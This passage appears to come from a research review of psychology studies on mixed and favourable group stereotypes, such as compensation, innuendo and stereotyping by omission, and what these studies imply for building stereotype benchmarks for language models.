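Israeli Arabs and the two Northern Irish samples had far fewer mixed stereotypes than expected from their levels of inequality. According to APS's *War and Peace and Stereotypes*, an account of a lecture by Fiske, these exceptions led the researchers to consider conflict. In *Ambivalent stereotypes link to peace, conflict, and inequality across 38 nations*, Durante, Fiske and colleagues (2017) then compared 49 samples with the Global Peace Index, which ranks countries by peacefulness. Mixed stereotypes were least common in very peaceful countries such as Denmark and high-conflict ones such as Pakistan, and most common in countries in between, such as the United States.

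The proposed explanation is that people in a violent conflict need to tell friends from enemies, while in a peaceful and fairly equal country nearly everyone except a few outcasts belongs to the national "us". In countries between these extremes, people need a more complicated story about who belongs and in what respect. Fiske acknowledges that the study included few high-conflict countries and cannot show causation. Princeton University's *Friend or foe?* (2017) adds that Fiske considers the differences between countries medium-sized by social science standards.

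*Mapping Ethnic Stereotypes and Their Antecedents in Russia* describes a 2018 survey of 438 ethnic Russians, who rated the country's 60 most numerous ethnic groups, including immigrants. Because Russia scores as a high-conflict country, the researchers expected few mixed stereotypes. They classed 16 of the 60 groups as mixed, and only nine belonged to a mixed cluster, all of them competent but cold. Warmth and competence correlated at 0.46, but this figure depends heavily on four groups at the extremes. Without Russians and Belarusians at the top and Chechens and Roma at the bottom, the correlation falls to 0.20 and is no longer significant.

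Mixed stereotypes were uncommon in Russia, but praise for outsiders still usually came with a fault. The linked-pair claim is about groups that people praise, and Russians praised few, so the results are less damaging to it than they look. Most groups landed in the middle (34) or low on both dimensions (14). Only 12 were in a cluster that was high on at least one dimension, and nine of those were cold. The three exceptions were Russians themselves, Belarusians and Serbs, all Orthodox Slavic peoples.

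The correlation is an imperfect measure of how strong the link is, because it rises both when a society has more all-good groups, which count against the linked-pair claim, and when it has more all-bad groups, which are irrelevant to the claim.

### Which stereotypes cross borders

In a 2017 review, *Prejudices in Cultural Contexts*, Fiske argues that prejudices about gender and age follow similar patterns across cultures, while those about race, ethnicity and religion vary a great deal.

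Gender and age each involve a difference in status between people who live together and depend on one another. Women and old people therefore tend to be seen as warm, because they cooperate with the higher-status group, but less competent. Men and middle-aged adults are seen as more competent than warm. Fiske cites meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, as support for both patterns. Stereotypes about social class are often similar, with rich people seen as competent but cold and poor people as warm but incompetent.

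The surveys mostly agree. Durante and colleagues found that old people consistently fell in the warm but incompetent cluster, along with children and disabled people, and that rich people consistently fell in the competent but cold one. Results for gender are a little less consistent. Students in all three East Asian samples rated men as more competent than warm, but those in Hong Kong gave women equal scores on both dimensions, and one of the 2002 surveys found that women were seen as both warm and competent. Ratings of poor people vary more. Americans rated them low on both warmth and competence, while all three East Asian samples rated them as warmer than competent.

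Stereotypes about race, ethnicity and religion have no such common pattern. Fiske describes them as responses to particular cultural contexts and "apparent accidents of history". Christians, for example, had one of the few all-good images in the United States, but students in Hong Kong thought them warmer than competent, and in Pakistan they attract intensely negative stereotypes. Muslims have a favourable image in Pakistan, but ethnic Russians rated Muslim peoples as less competent than Western Christian ones and less warm than Eastern Christian ones.

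Such stereotypes can also change quickly. Ethnic Russians once rated Ukrainians highly, but by 2018 Ukrainians were in the middle cluster. The researchers suggest that the political crisis between Russia and Ukraine and hostile media coverage caused the change.

A benchmark of nationalities and religions thus covers the groups on which Fiske expects the least agreement. For gender or age, its builder could reasonably use the theory to predict which unfavourable stereotype goes with a favourable one, then check the prediction. For a religion, the pairs found in an American survey might be wrong for another country, where a favourable stereotype may have a different unfavourable partner or none. An entry such as (Christians, trustworthy) is incomplete unless it records who holds the belief, and preferably when the builder collected it. Whether people in different regions find the same attribute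 offensive is a separate question.

One partial exception is that both Europeans and Russians tended to see people from richer countries as competent but cold. Both groups saw Germans this way, and Russians also applied the stereotype to Americans, the Japanese and the Chinese, among others. If a benchmark contains praise for the competence of such a nationality, it would make sense to check for an accusation of coldness too. The surveys are much less useful for poorer countries, because Europeans saw the southern members of the European Union as warm, but Russians put Uzbeks and Tajiks in the cluster that was low on both warmth and competence.

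### A rival account of the dimensions

All these surveys asked respondents to rate groups on warmth and competence, so the results cannot show that people would have thought of those dimensions by themselves. In *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups*, Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2016) instead worked out the dimensions from judgements of how similar groups are to one another, without telling participants which traits to consider.

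Across seven studies with 4,451 people, Koch and colleagues found that the most important dimension was agency, meaning a group's power and socioeconomic success. Agency is close to competence but also includes wealth and status. The second dimension was beliefs, from conservative to progressive. *Altruistic Giving Toward Refugees*, which borrowed the scales, measured beliefs with pairs such as traditional–modern and religious–science-oriented. Communion, Koch and colleagues' name for warmth, emerged from a group's position on agency and beliefs rather than as a separate dimension.

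If they are right, the linked-pair argument is somewhat weaker. It depends on two dimensions that each have a clearly better end, so that a group can be good on one and bad on the other. Beliefs have no such end, because some people use "traditional" as praise and others as criticism, so a group seen as successful and traditional has no agreed fault. The finding does not rule out the "clever but cold" stereotype, since people evidently can rate groups on warmth and agree well enough to produce stable averages. But it suggests that the surveys may overstate how often people think of coldness unprompted, which matters for a benchmark meant to record what people actually say about groups.

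Supporters of both models have since worked together on Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2020), which narrowed the dispute to whether people spontaneously distinguish groups by their beliefs or by their warmth. Abele, Ellemers and colleagues, including Fiske and Koch, then brought together the proponents of five competing models to set out their agreements and remaining disagreements. One option is to use the stereotype content model to describe how people evaluate several groups and Koch's model to describe how they organise many. A benchmark with dozens of nationalities looks more like the second case.

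*Dimensions of Stereotypes About Groups* accommodates both views in a broader list of six commonly used dimensions: morality and friendliness (the two parts of warmth), ability and assertiveness (the two parts of competence), status, and beliefs. Splitting warmth and competence also allows for a mixed stereotype within either one, such as friendly but dishonest, which an average warmth score would hide.

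Even six dimensions do not cover everything people say about groups. The Indian students' example (Jains, vegetarian) describes a practice. It could be classed under beliefs, since the practice is religious, but it does not indicate whether Jains are warm or competent. "Musical" describes a talent, but calling a people musical hardly judges their general competence, and the model does not predict which fault should accompany it. Some listeners may well take "musical" to mean "not intellectual", but that would need its own evidence. A benchmark builder who wants to keep such entries, or to label them as possibly harmful, needs other reasons, such as the harm that a pleasant generalisation can do by itself.

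## Experiments on omission and compensation in descriptions of people

Psychologists have run experiments on what people assume about a group or a person when they hear only praise. In 1920 Edward Thorndike described the halo effect, the tendency to let a general impression of someone as good or bad influence judgements of each of their qualities. If it applies here, people who hear that a group is clever should also judge it to be warmer, whereas the inference reading of the linked-pair claim predicts that they will judge it to be colder.

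### The compensation effect

The research began with real groups. In *The Dimensional Compensation Model*, Yzerbyt (2018) recounts that French and Belgian participants agreed that the French were more competent and the Belgians warmer. Both sides may just have known the stereotype, so Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues (2005) invented a Blue group and a Green group for *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment*.

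Participants read 32 cards, each describing something a member of one of two groups had done. In the version that varied competence, eight of each group's 16 cards were about competence. Six of those eight were favourable for one group, and six were unfavourable for the other. Each group also had four neutral cards and four about warmth, two favourable and two unfavourable. Participants sorted the cards by group, reread them, wrote a short description of each group and rated both on traits such as "capable" and "sociable".

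The cards gave both groups the same record on warmth, yet participants judged the more competent group to be less warm. When the researchers varied warmth instead, the warmer group seemed less competent. This compensation effect is surprising because raters in a pretest had tended to see the competent behaviours as slightly warm too, so the cards favoured a halo effect, in which the more competent group would also seem warmer.

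Kervyn, Judd and Yzerbyt (2009), in *You want to appear competent?*, showed 79 Colorado students similar cards, now with clear information on both dimensions. For some students, one group was better on both. For the others, each group was better on one. The evidence for a difference on each dimension was equally strong in both conditions, six cards against two. The average gap students saw between the groups was about a quarter larger when the groups had opposite strengths (4.19 points out of a possible 8) than when one group was better on both (3.29).

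People may also seek information that fits the compensatory pattern. In a follow-up that Yzerbyt describes, participants chose questions to ask each group, and they already assumed this pattern when choosing questions on the dimension they knew little about. Other people answered the questions, and a third set of participants, who read only the answers, also formed compensatory impressions.

### When the effect disappears

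All these participants judged two groups side by side. In another of the 2005 experiments, each participant read about only one group, either competent or incompetent, and participants rated the competent group slightly warmer. This is the closest of the compensation experiments to a direct test of the inference reading, and its result does not support that reading. The test is imperfect because a neutral description would have been a better baseline than an incompetent group.

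Yzerbyt replies that people can rarely avoid comparing groups in ordinary life, especially when they belong to one of them. That is plausible, but it means that the fault people infer depends on which groups they compare. Participants saw Canada as more competent than warm if they had just rated Brazil, but as more warm than competent if they had just rated Japan. A benchmark entry that praises Canadians does not specify which group a reader will compare them with.

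The order of questions can affect how ratings of intelligence and warmth relate to each other. In *The complexity of relations between dimensions of social perception*, Judd, Garcia-Marques and Yzerbyt (2019) had people rate photographs of faces on both traits. Participants in one study rated every face on one trait before starting on the other, while those in a second study rated each face on both traits before moving to the next. The researchers expected a halo effect in the first study and compensation in the second, and the relation between the faces' average scores did change sign.

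Compensation also depends on how the groups get along. Psychology students compared themselves with students in other departments, from future doctors to auxiliary nurses. They compensated when the other department had clearly higher or lower status and posed no threat. When they heard that the other department might take over their building, they favoured their own group on both dimensions. In *Compensation is for real*, Cambon and Yzerbyt (2016) similarly found that among existing groups, large status differences, which people tended to see as legitimate, produced compensation, while smaller ones produced favouritism.

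People may give some of this praise out of politeness. In *Direct and indirect dimensional compensation*, Schmitz and Yzerbyt added a reaction-time test, which measures how readily people associate a group with a trait and leaves less room for politeness. Outside observers compensated on both the questionnaire and the test, so politeness cannot explain the whole effect. But participants assigned to the more competent group rated the other group as warmer only on the questionnaire.

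Finally, the compensation effect seems confined to warmth and competence. Schmitz and Yzerbyt note that when researchers asked about healthiness, they found a halo effect instead. Praise such as "musical" may also produce a halo effect.

### What speakers leave out

Real listeners, unlike participants in the card experiments, hear a speaker who has chosen what to mention, and that choice may be informative. Bergsieker, Leslie and colleagues (2012) therefore studied speakers in *Stereotyping by Omission*. They reasoned that people want to be truthful without seeming unkind, and that someone with a mixed impression can do both by mentioning only the good part.

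In Study 1, 120 students read about a fellow student called Pat, who was intelligent or unintelligent and kind or unkind. They then rated, from 1 to 6, how likely they were to make various remarks about Pat to a casual acquaintance. For the intelligent but unkind Pat, "smart" scored 4.94 and "smart but mean" 3.47. For the kind but unintelligent Pat, "nice" scored 5.50 and "nice but stupid" 2.10, a larger gap. When Pat had neither virtue, the students were as unwilling to invent praise as to criticise, so they were not simply being positive about everyone.

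Study 2 varied the audience. The 96 participants, none of them Black, read that Pat was a Black student, and rated what they would say to an acquaintance, to a close friend and privately to themselves:

| Audience | "Smart" | "Smart but mean" | "Nice" | "Nice but stupid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 5.11 | 4.14 | 5.07 | 2.89 |
| A close friend | 4.82 | 3.43 | 5.32 | 2.04 |
| A casual acquaintance | 4.79 | 2.46 | 5.32 | 1.57 |

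The praise hardly changes from one audience to the next, while the fault becomes much less likely as the audience becomes more public.

In Study 3, 207 students described Pat in their own words, and other people judged how much each description revealed about Pat's warmth or competence. Students who imagined talking to new acquaintances revealed less about Pat's bad trait (unkindness when Pat was intelligent, lack of intelligence when Pat was kind) than students who imagined describing Pat to themselves, but no less about the good trait. Worries about seeming gossipy, judgemental or impolite statistically accounted for the difference between audiences, while uncertainty about Pat and concern for honesty did not.

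### Trait lists from 1932 to 2007

For Study 4, Bergsieker and colleagues used the Princeton trait lists that Katz and Braly began. Researchers had repeated the exercise in 1950 and 1967, and between 2000 and 2007 another 135 Princeton students chose from the same 84 adjectives to describe the same ten groups. The scores below show the average favourability, from −2 to 2, of the warmth or competence words among the adjectives chosen most often for each group. A score of exactly zero usually means that those adjectives included no words for that dimension.

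| Group | Warmth, 1932 | Warmth, 2000–07 | Competence, 1932 | Competence, 2000–07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germans | −0.32 | 0.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Jews | −0.79 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| Chinese | −0.58 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Japanese | −0.58 | 0.08 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Irish | −0.16 | 0.06 | 1.32 | 0.00 |
| African Americans | 0.45 | 0.00 | −1.27 | 0.00 |
| Italians | −0.23 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
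| Turks | −1.73 | 0.00 | −1.37 | 0.00 |
| English | 0.85 | 0.63 | 1.29 | 1.19 |
| Americans | 0.34 | 0.59 | 1.35 | 0.02 |

Bergsieker and colleagues call the pattern stereotyping by omission. Unfavourable content fades to neutral instead of turning into its opposite, while favourable content stays. The first four rows fit this very well. Students in 1932 saw these groups as competent but cold, and later students still mentioned the competence but said almost nothing about warmth.

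The other rows fit the pattern less well. All six groups with a mixed image in 1932 lost the unfavourable half, but the Irish and African Americans also lost their favourable scores. Students still chose mostly pleasant words for African Americans, such as "musical" and "very religious", but these belong to neither dimension. Italians came to be described as the warmest group on the list instead of fading to neutral.

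Participants could pick only five adjectives, so strong praise might have left no room for a fault. In Study 5, another 165 students rated the same groups on separate warmth and competence scales, which removed this limit. Germans, Jews, Chinese and Japanese people averaged 4.14 out of 5 for competence and 2.82 for warmth. The warmth score is close to the middle of the scale, so the negative half of the stereotype was not strong even when participants had room to express it.

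The Princeton students' lists cannot show whether people have given up a belief or are hiding it. Bergsieker and colleagues attribute the change in the lists to stronger norms against prejudice. They rule out one other explanation, the arrival of women and more non-White students, by showing that White men's answers followed the same pattern. But they acknowledge that the data cannot test the role of norms, and that some of the change may be a real decline in prejudice. The experiments with Pat show that people omit faults they have just read about, but not whether a student in 2007 privately thought Germans were cold.

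### What listeners fill in

Kervyn, Bergsieker and Fiske (2012), in *The innuendo effect*, tested the other side of the conversation. They asked 139 students to imagine choosing a fourth member for a holiday trip or a class project. The students had missed a meeting with a candidate, again called Pat, and asked two companions for their impression. The companions paused and said, "Well, Pat...", followed by one of three compliments. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how warm and competent the companions seemed to think Pat was:

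| What the companions said about Pat | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Made a very positive overall impression | 4.98 | 5.02 |
| Very nice, sociable and outgoing | 5.59 | 4.18 |
| Very smart, hard-working and competent | 3.84 | 5.78 |

Praise on one dimension lowered the rating on the other by about a point, which Kervyn and colleagues call the innuendo effect. Students also thought a "smart" Pat was less suitable for the trip than a Pat who had made a good general impression (3.17 against 4.15), and a "nice" Pat was less suitable for the project (3.96 against 5.26).

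The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the control was also a compliment and could raise both ratings. Scores of 3.84 and 4.18 are near the midpoint of 4, so listeners may only have declined to assume a virtue. There is better evidence that they inferred a fault in their answers to a question about how Pat compared with other candidates, where the "smart" Pat scored 3.10 for likeability, well below the midpoint. The companions' pause may also have contributed to the effect. It was the same in every condition, so it cannot explain the effect alone, but a hesitation followed by one-sided praise is a strong hint of a fault.

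A second experiment, with 102 students and a candidate called Ryan or Molly, found a similar drop, from 5.32 to 4.24, on whichever trait mattered more for the task. Kervyn and colleagues then gave the students' written descriptions to 161 American adults. Some of the students had stated the implied fault explicitly. One, who had heard only that Molly was nice, sociable and outgoing, wrote that she had trouble paying attention and would not get work done. For the class project, readers of descriptions based on warmth alone rated Molly's competence at 3.78, against 5.40 for readers of descriptions based on general praise. Ryan's ratings showed no such drop (4.74 against 4.57). The students' own ratings had not differed reliably by gender, so the difference appeared only when other people read their descriptions. It matches the stereotype of women as warm but less competent.

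Pat, Ryan and Molly are individuals, and Bergsieker and colleagues left it to future work to test whether hearing a favourable stereotype of a whole group makes people infer a particular fault. *How innuendo shapes impressions of task and intimacy groups*, by Benson, Azizi and colleagues, later adapted the method to groups, but these were groups a person might choose to join, which are very different from nationalities or religions.

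Study 5 of the omission research contains a rough test of whether readers infer a fault when a description leaves out warmth or competence. Another 258 students read the adjectives that the 2000–07 participants had chosen for each group, without the group's name, and rated warmth and competence from 1 to 7. The Turkish list had no words for either dimension, so it can serve as a baseline. It scored 4.07 for warmth and 4.23 for competence. The German and Jewish lists had positive competence words but no warmth words, and they scored 3.74 and 4.04 for warmth, respectively. The Italian list had warmth words but no competence words, and it scored 4.53 for competence, slightly above the baseline. Only the German list gives any sign that readers inferred a fault. This is weak evidence because the lists differ in other ways too, but it suggests that innuendo about unnamed groups is at best unreliable.

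In the experiments, innuendo occurred with individuals, and a halo appeared when people judged one group alone. The summary in In-Mind's *Social Judgment*, that people apply halo effects to individuals and trade-offs to groups, is therefore too simple. Whether listeners are comparing, or have reason to think that the speaker is holding something back, is a better guide to which effect to expect.

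### Favourable statements in text data

A favourable statement in a text may be what remains of a mixed stereotype after its author has left out the fault. The experiments with Pat suggest that people addressing a fairly public audience, as they do in newspapers, signed posts or interviews, keep the praise and drop the rest. A benchmark built from such sources could therefore include (Germans, efficient) without its negative counterpart, even if many contributors also think Germans are cold. Asking people which stereotypes exist in society, as several benchmark builders do, should reduce the problem, because contributors need not present the belief as their own. Anonymous collection and older sources such as the 1932 lists could help find the missing half, though an old stereotype may no longer be current.

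A lone compliment is weak evidence of which impression the speaker holds. In Study 1 of the omission research, students were about as willing to describe Pat with a single compliment when Pat was intelligent and kind (5.10) as to say only "smart" when Pat was intelligent and unkind (4.94). Their willingness to give the full description differed more, scoring 4.70 when Pat was intelligent and kind and 3.47 when Pat was intelligent but unkind. Leaving out warmth is therefore more informative in a long profile, where the writer had room to mention it, than in the single sentences that benchmarks usually contain.

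The experiments support the claim that one-sided praise can convey a fault when the speaker seems to be avoiding a relevant subject, or when the listener is comparing two groups of unequal status. They do not establish that a bare statement such as "Germans are efficient" conveys "Germans are cold", which would have been the most useful finding for the linked-pair argument. A pair of group and attribute in a dataset includes neither circumstance, so a builder cannot assume that readers will infer the fault. To label (Germans, efficient) as an implied insult, a builder would need evidence about how people read "Germans are efficient" in the setting where a model produces it.

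## Experiments on the effects of hearing positive stereotypes

Sentences like "Germans are efficient" could do harm even if no reader concludes from them that Germans are cold. They could change what outsiders believe about a group, how outsiders treat its members, or how the members feel and perform.

### What outsiders believe after reading praise

In *The insidious (and ironic) effects of positive stereotypes*, Kay, Day and colleagues (2013) suspected that people challenge negative stereotypes but let positive ones pass, so the positive ones may influence them more. They wrote a fake newspaper article about an invented Harvard study of athletic ability in 14,000 Americans. It mentioned, as a side finding, that Black people scored higher than White people, even in childhood. A matching article made an unfavourable claim about Black people's intelligence. From Study 2 onwards, a control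 group read about seabed exploration.

In Study 1, participants wrote down whether they had noticed any bias in the article, and in Study 2 they rated their current emotions. In Study 3, participants took what they thought was an unrelated survey about how much nature, rather than upbringing, explains the differences between pairs of groups, including Black and White people. Kay and colleagues then repeated Study 3 with new students.

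Study 4 replaced the intelligence article with one describing Black Americans as more violent. Participants then read ten short profiles of men, two of whom had stereotypically Black names, and rated how likely each was to cheat or be involved in a crime. The table gives the number of participants before the researchers excluded up to 13 per study for being suspicious of the study. All scales run from 1 to 9.

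| Study | Participants | Measure | Favourable article | Unfavourable article | Seabed article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 students | Share who reported bias | 44.4% | 73.9% | – |
| 2 | 48 students | Negative emotions | 2.04 | 3.18 | 2.14 |
| 3 | 154 students | Belief that Black–White differences are natural | 6.04 | 4.88 | 5.05 |
| 3, repeated | 98 students | Belief that Black–White differences are natural | 6.97 | 5.77 | 5.67 |
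| 4 | 107 US adults | Black-named men likely to cheat or commit crimes | 5.27 | 4.49 | 4.43 |

Study 4 is the most relevant to the linked-pair claim because a positive stereotype led to harsher judgements. People who had read about Black Americans' athletic talent judged the Black-named men more harshly than people who had read about the seabed. Those who had read that Black Americans are more violent judged these men almost exactly as the seabed group did. Ratings of the White-named men did not differ reliably between groups.

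Kay and colleagues propose that beliefs about a group are connected in memory, so that one brings the others to mind. An insult puts people on guard, so they hold the other beliefs back, but a compliment does not. On this account, the negative belief comes from whatever else people associate with the group. It does not come from the positive trait itself, since being athletic does not suggest being a criminal, or from a trade-off between warmth and competence.

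The evidence is weaker than five successes out of five suggests. The main tests gave p-values between 0.018 and 0.041. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the articles made no difference, and psychologists usually treat a result as statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A series of large studies of a real effect would normally produce some much smaller values. No outside team seems to have published a replication.

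Kay and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one favourable stereotype, and that articles citing *Science* and *Nature* may themselves suggest a biological difference. A chatbot's confident explanation of why one group is better at sport might have a similar effect. The experiments provide less evidence about the effects of single sentences like those in most benchmarks.

Some evidence also comes from studies of single sentences. In *True and Moral by Repetition*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) showed Americans 20 favourable stereotypes, such as "Women are nurturing", for two seconds each, then showed them again mixed with 20 new ones. In the first experiment, 60 people rated the repeated sentences as slightly truer than the new ones (4.14 against 3.93 on a six-point scale). In the second, 90 people also rated the repeated sentences as slightly truer (65.6 against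 63.2 on a 100-point scale), and another 90 thought it slightly less wrong to apply the repeated stereotypes to a new member of the group (42.1 against 44.2).

These effects are small, but the researchers registered their plans in advance and found the effect on perceived truth twice. Repetition makes many kinds of statement more believable, so the effect is not specific to favourable stereotypes. It is still a reason for bias benchmarks to count them, because a widely used model may repeat the same ones to millions of people.

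### How members of the group react

Siy and Cheryan (2016) asked whether people who hear a favourable stereotype of their own group suspect the speaker of holding unfavourable ones too. They call this effect a negative echo. In Study 1, women imagined situations such as a classmate recruiting volunteers for a children's hospital. In one version he said "Women are really nurturing", and in another he didn't. The women then rated, from 1 to 7, how much he thought they were spineless, fussy, whiny and so on.

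Study 2 used the same method with Asian Americans, who imagined hearing, for example, that Asians are good at maths, and rated whether the speaker thought them cold, cheap or bad at driving. In Study 3, participants saw a questionnaire on which a White person had agreed with favourable stereotypes of Asian Americans. In one version, he had also rejected three unfavourable ones.

In Study 4, each participant met in person with a White student who was secretly working for the researchers and who handed them a set of problems. The student told some participants, "I know all Asians are good at math." The student mentioned race to the others only while filling in a form ("I'm White, and you're Asian").

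| Study | Participants | Comparison | Unfavourable beliefs attributed to the speaker | Perceived prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 women | Praise or no such remark | 3.62 or 2.34 (d = 1.22) | 4.19 or 1.50 (d = 2.18) |
| 2 | 206 Asian Americans | Praise or no such remark | 3.73 or 2.37 (d = 1.19) | 4.25 or 1.97 (d = 1.73) |
| 3 | 116 Asian Americans | Praise alone or with insults rejected | 2.71 or 1.36 (d = 1.13) | 3.44 or 2.06 (d = 1.07) |
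| 4 | 97 Asian Americans | Praise or a mention of race | 2.87 or 2.38 (d = 0.57) | 4.13 or 2.03 (d = 1.74) |

The effect size d is a difference measured in standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. The samples in Studies 1 and 2 also include people who were praised as individuals ("You are nurturing"), so these comparisons involve fewer people than the sample sizes in the table.

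These effects are large, but the scores for unfavourable beliefs in the table are all below the midpoint of 4. The compliment made people more suspicious without convincing most of them that the speaker held the unfavourable beliefs. Participants were also responding to faults the researchers had listed, so the ratings do not show how often people would have thought of them unprompted.

The suspicions did not depend on the trade-off between warmth and competence. When Siy and Cheryan removed faults such as "cold" and "antisocial" from Study 2, the effect was just as large (d = 1.22). In Study 5, 106 Asian American men imagined hearing the same praise about either Asians or men. They attributed more negative stereotypes of Asians, such as being bad at English, to the speaker who praised Asians (3.02 against 2.46), and more negative stereotypes of men, such as arrogance, to the speaker who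 praised men (3.24 against 2.80).

People therefore suspected different faults depending on the group named, even when the compliment was the same. A benchmark builder who wants to know what "Asians are good at math" may convey to Asian Americans should look up the other stereotypes of Asians, on any dimension.

Listeners also thought the speaker was prejudiced, but this finding is harder to interpret. Siy and Cheryan argue that listeners thought so because they inferred that the speaker held unfavourable beliefs. In their statistical models, those inferences account for 23% of the rise in perceived prejudice in Study 1, 39% in Study 2 and only 9% in Study 4, going by the change in the coefficients. The data also fit the reverse order, in which people first decide that the speaker is prejudiced and then infer the unfavourable beliefs. Study 3 manipulated the inference directly, and perceived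 prejudice fell when the speaker rejected the insults. But rejecting insults also shows goodwill, which could itself lower the rating.

Much of the reaction seems to come from feeling reduced to a group. Women who heard the compliment in Study 1 agreed much more strongly that the speaker saw them only in terms of their gender (5.51 against 3.44). Delivery also matters. The researchers dropped 21 participants from Study 4 because one of the students working for them had made the remark jokingly, and with those participants included, the effect on attributed beliefs was only borderline (p = 0.05). No outside group seems to have replicated these studies or Kay and colleagues' experiments.

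In experiments that Alexander Czopp published in 2008, Black participants liked a White man less and thought he was more prejudiced when he praised Black athletes than when he did not, while White participants liked him equally in both cases. Whether raters consider a compliment offensive may therefore depend on which group they belong to.

### Differences between cultures and individuals

Members of a praised group also differ in how they react to the praise. When Daphna Oyserman and Izumi Sakamoto asked Asian American students about the label "model minority", 52% reacted negatively and 26% positively.

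Culture may explain some of the variation. According to the University of Washington page on Cheryan's research, positive stereotypes can do more harm in American settings than in Asian ones, because they make people feel denied their individuality. In a 2013 study, Siy and Cheryan found that Asian Americans born abroad and those born in the United States felt equally reduced to their group, but among those born abroad, this feeling did not predict how negatively they reacted to the speaker.

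That does not mean people in Asia welcome every compliment. In *The Attitude of Work-Oriented and Family-Oriented Chinese Women*, Song, Li and colleagues (2021) tested reactions to *xianhui*, usually translated as "virtuous", a traditional compliment for a kind woman who looks after her family. Female students read about a man who called a woman virtuous "like most women", virtuous as an individual, or simply good. In a second experiment, the man described the participant herself.

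Women who planned to put work before family liked both "virtuous" versions less than family-oriented women did. Song and colleagues considered three explanations: that the word reduces a woman to a member of her group, that it implies she is incompetent, and that it implies she should devote herself to her family. Their analysis supported the third.

### Performance

Favourable stereotypes can help or hinder people at the things others expect them to be good at. In a 1999 experiment, Margaret Shih, Todd Pittinsky and Nalini Ambady gave Asian American women a maths test after a questionnaire that drew attention to their ethnicity, their gender or neither. Those asked about their ethnicity did best. But a year later, Sapna Cheryan and Galen Bodenhausen found that Asian American women did worse after being reminded of their ethnicity.

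One proposed explanation is that a subtle reminder of a positive stereotype gives people confidence, while an open one makes them feel that others expect success, so they perform worse under the pressure. In experiments, Chinese migrant children and rural college students also performed worse after researchers made them think about favourable views of their group.

The benefit now looks doubtful. FORRT's *Stereotype Susceptibility*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the 1999 experiment. Gibson and colleagues (2014) found the effect only after excluding participants who did not know the stereotypes. *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility* (Moon and Roeder, 2014), a preregistered study, found no effect on maths scores. These results are a reason to be cautious about the proposed contrast between subtle and open reminders, though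 they do not directly test the harm from open praise.

A positive stereotype may also hinder people in areas it does not mention. Women who hear that women are caring may worry about confirming the belief that women are bad at maths. Psychologists call this worry stereotype threat. Experiments on gender have found signs of it after people hear positive stereotypes, mainly among those who care about doing well in the subject.

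### Other benefits

Favourable stereotypes can give people a valued identity. In one American study, girls and Black children by about age nine accepted favourable beliefs about their own group, such as that reading is for girls or sport is for Black people, but rejected unfavourable ones. People can evidently separate the two halves of a stereotype when it benefits them. In another experiment, older people did better on memory tests after researchers subtly reminded them that age is associated with wisdom.

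A positive stereotype of one group can even offset a negative stereotype of another. In a 2011 study by Jessica Remedios and colleagues, participants rated gay Black men more favourably than straight Black men, but did not rate gay White men more favourably than straight White men. One explanation is that the stereotype of gay men as warm weakened the stereotype of Black men as threatening.

Another reported advantage comes from a 2008 study, which found that men whose society seemed under threat became more romantically interested in women who fit flattering traditional ideals. FORRT's *Loving Those Who Justify Inequality* records two failed replications of that finding.

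### Advice and blame

Positive stereotypes can lead people to give bad advice. In 2010, Czopp asked White participants to act as careers counsellors for a high-school student who struggled academically but excelled at sport. Some saw a photograph of a Black student and others a White one. Men who strongly endorsed positive stereotypes of Black people advised the Black student to spend more time on sport at the expense of schoolwork, and advised the White student to do the opposite. The advice to the Black student was poor because very few school athletes become professionals.

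How much the counsellors disliked Black people in general did not predict what they recommended, which suggests that they meant well. But a counsellor could like a Black student, believe that Black students are less academic and recommend sport for that reason. The experiment shows that steering does not require hostility, but it leaves open whether an unfavourable belief about ability is involved.

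High expectations can also lead to harsher blame. Walzer and Czopp asked participants to imagine being jurors in the trial of a parent who accidentally left a baby in a hot car, where it died. Participants blamed a mother more than a father for the same mistake, and rated her as a less competent parent. Either the belief that women are naturally good with children or the belief that childcare is a mother's job would explain this. Participants did not hear a favourable stereotype, so the study cannot show which belief was responsible.

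### Support for inequality

Compliments to a disadvantaged group may also make its disadvantage seem fair. In Kay and Jost (2003), people who read about characters who were poor but happy or rich but miserable expressed more support for the existing social order than people who read about characters who were poor and unhappy or rich and happy. Descriptions of characters as "poor but honest" or "rich but dishonest" had the same effect.

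Julia Becker and Stephen Wright (2011) found that flattering traditional stereotypes of women made women less willing to take part in collective action for equality, while hostile ones made them more willing. Flattering stereotypes can therefore do more harm than hostile ones on this outcome, because hostile ones provoke resistance.

Later tests of the wider theory have had mixed results. The theory also predicts that people who feel their society is threatened will change how they describe disadvantaged groups to make inequality seem fairer. *Examining the impact of system threat on evaluation of the poor* reports two online experiments in which threat had no effect on ratings of the poor. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification* lists a failed replication in Japan by Kakimoto and colleagues (2026). Kay and Jost's original result may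 still be right, because they tested whether stereotypes lead people to accept inequality, whereas these studies tested whether threat leads to stereotyping.

FORRT's *Stressing the Advantages of Female Leadership Can Place Women at a Disadvantage* records a successful 2022 replication of a narrower claim, from the 2017 study with the same title. The replication team warned the media against exaggerating women's strengths as leaders.

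### Which harms need an unfavourable partner

The harsher judgements in Kay and colleagues' Study 4 and the suspicions in Siy and Cheryan's experiments both depend on unfavourable stereotypes that people already know. Praise for Black athletes cannot remind people of a stereotype about Black criminals that they have never encountered. These harms should therefore be weaker for groups with few unfavourable stereotypes, although neither team tested this. Stereotype threat also depends on an unfavourable belief about the group's ability.

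A compliment can also cause harm when the listener suspects no insult behind it. Someone can resent being treated as a member of a group rather than as an individual, or perform badly under the pressure of others' expecting success. The work-oriented women in China disliked a role that the praise itself prescribed. Readers of the article about athletic talent also became more inclined to see racial differences as natural, although the article contained nothing unfavourable about Black people.

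The effect of "poor but happy" lies between the two. It requires a disadvantage, lack of money, but readers need not believe that poor people have any fault. A benchmark builder who looked only for an unfavourable trait to pair with "happy" would miss why the compliment matters.

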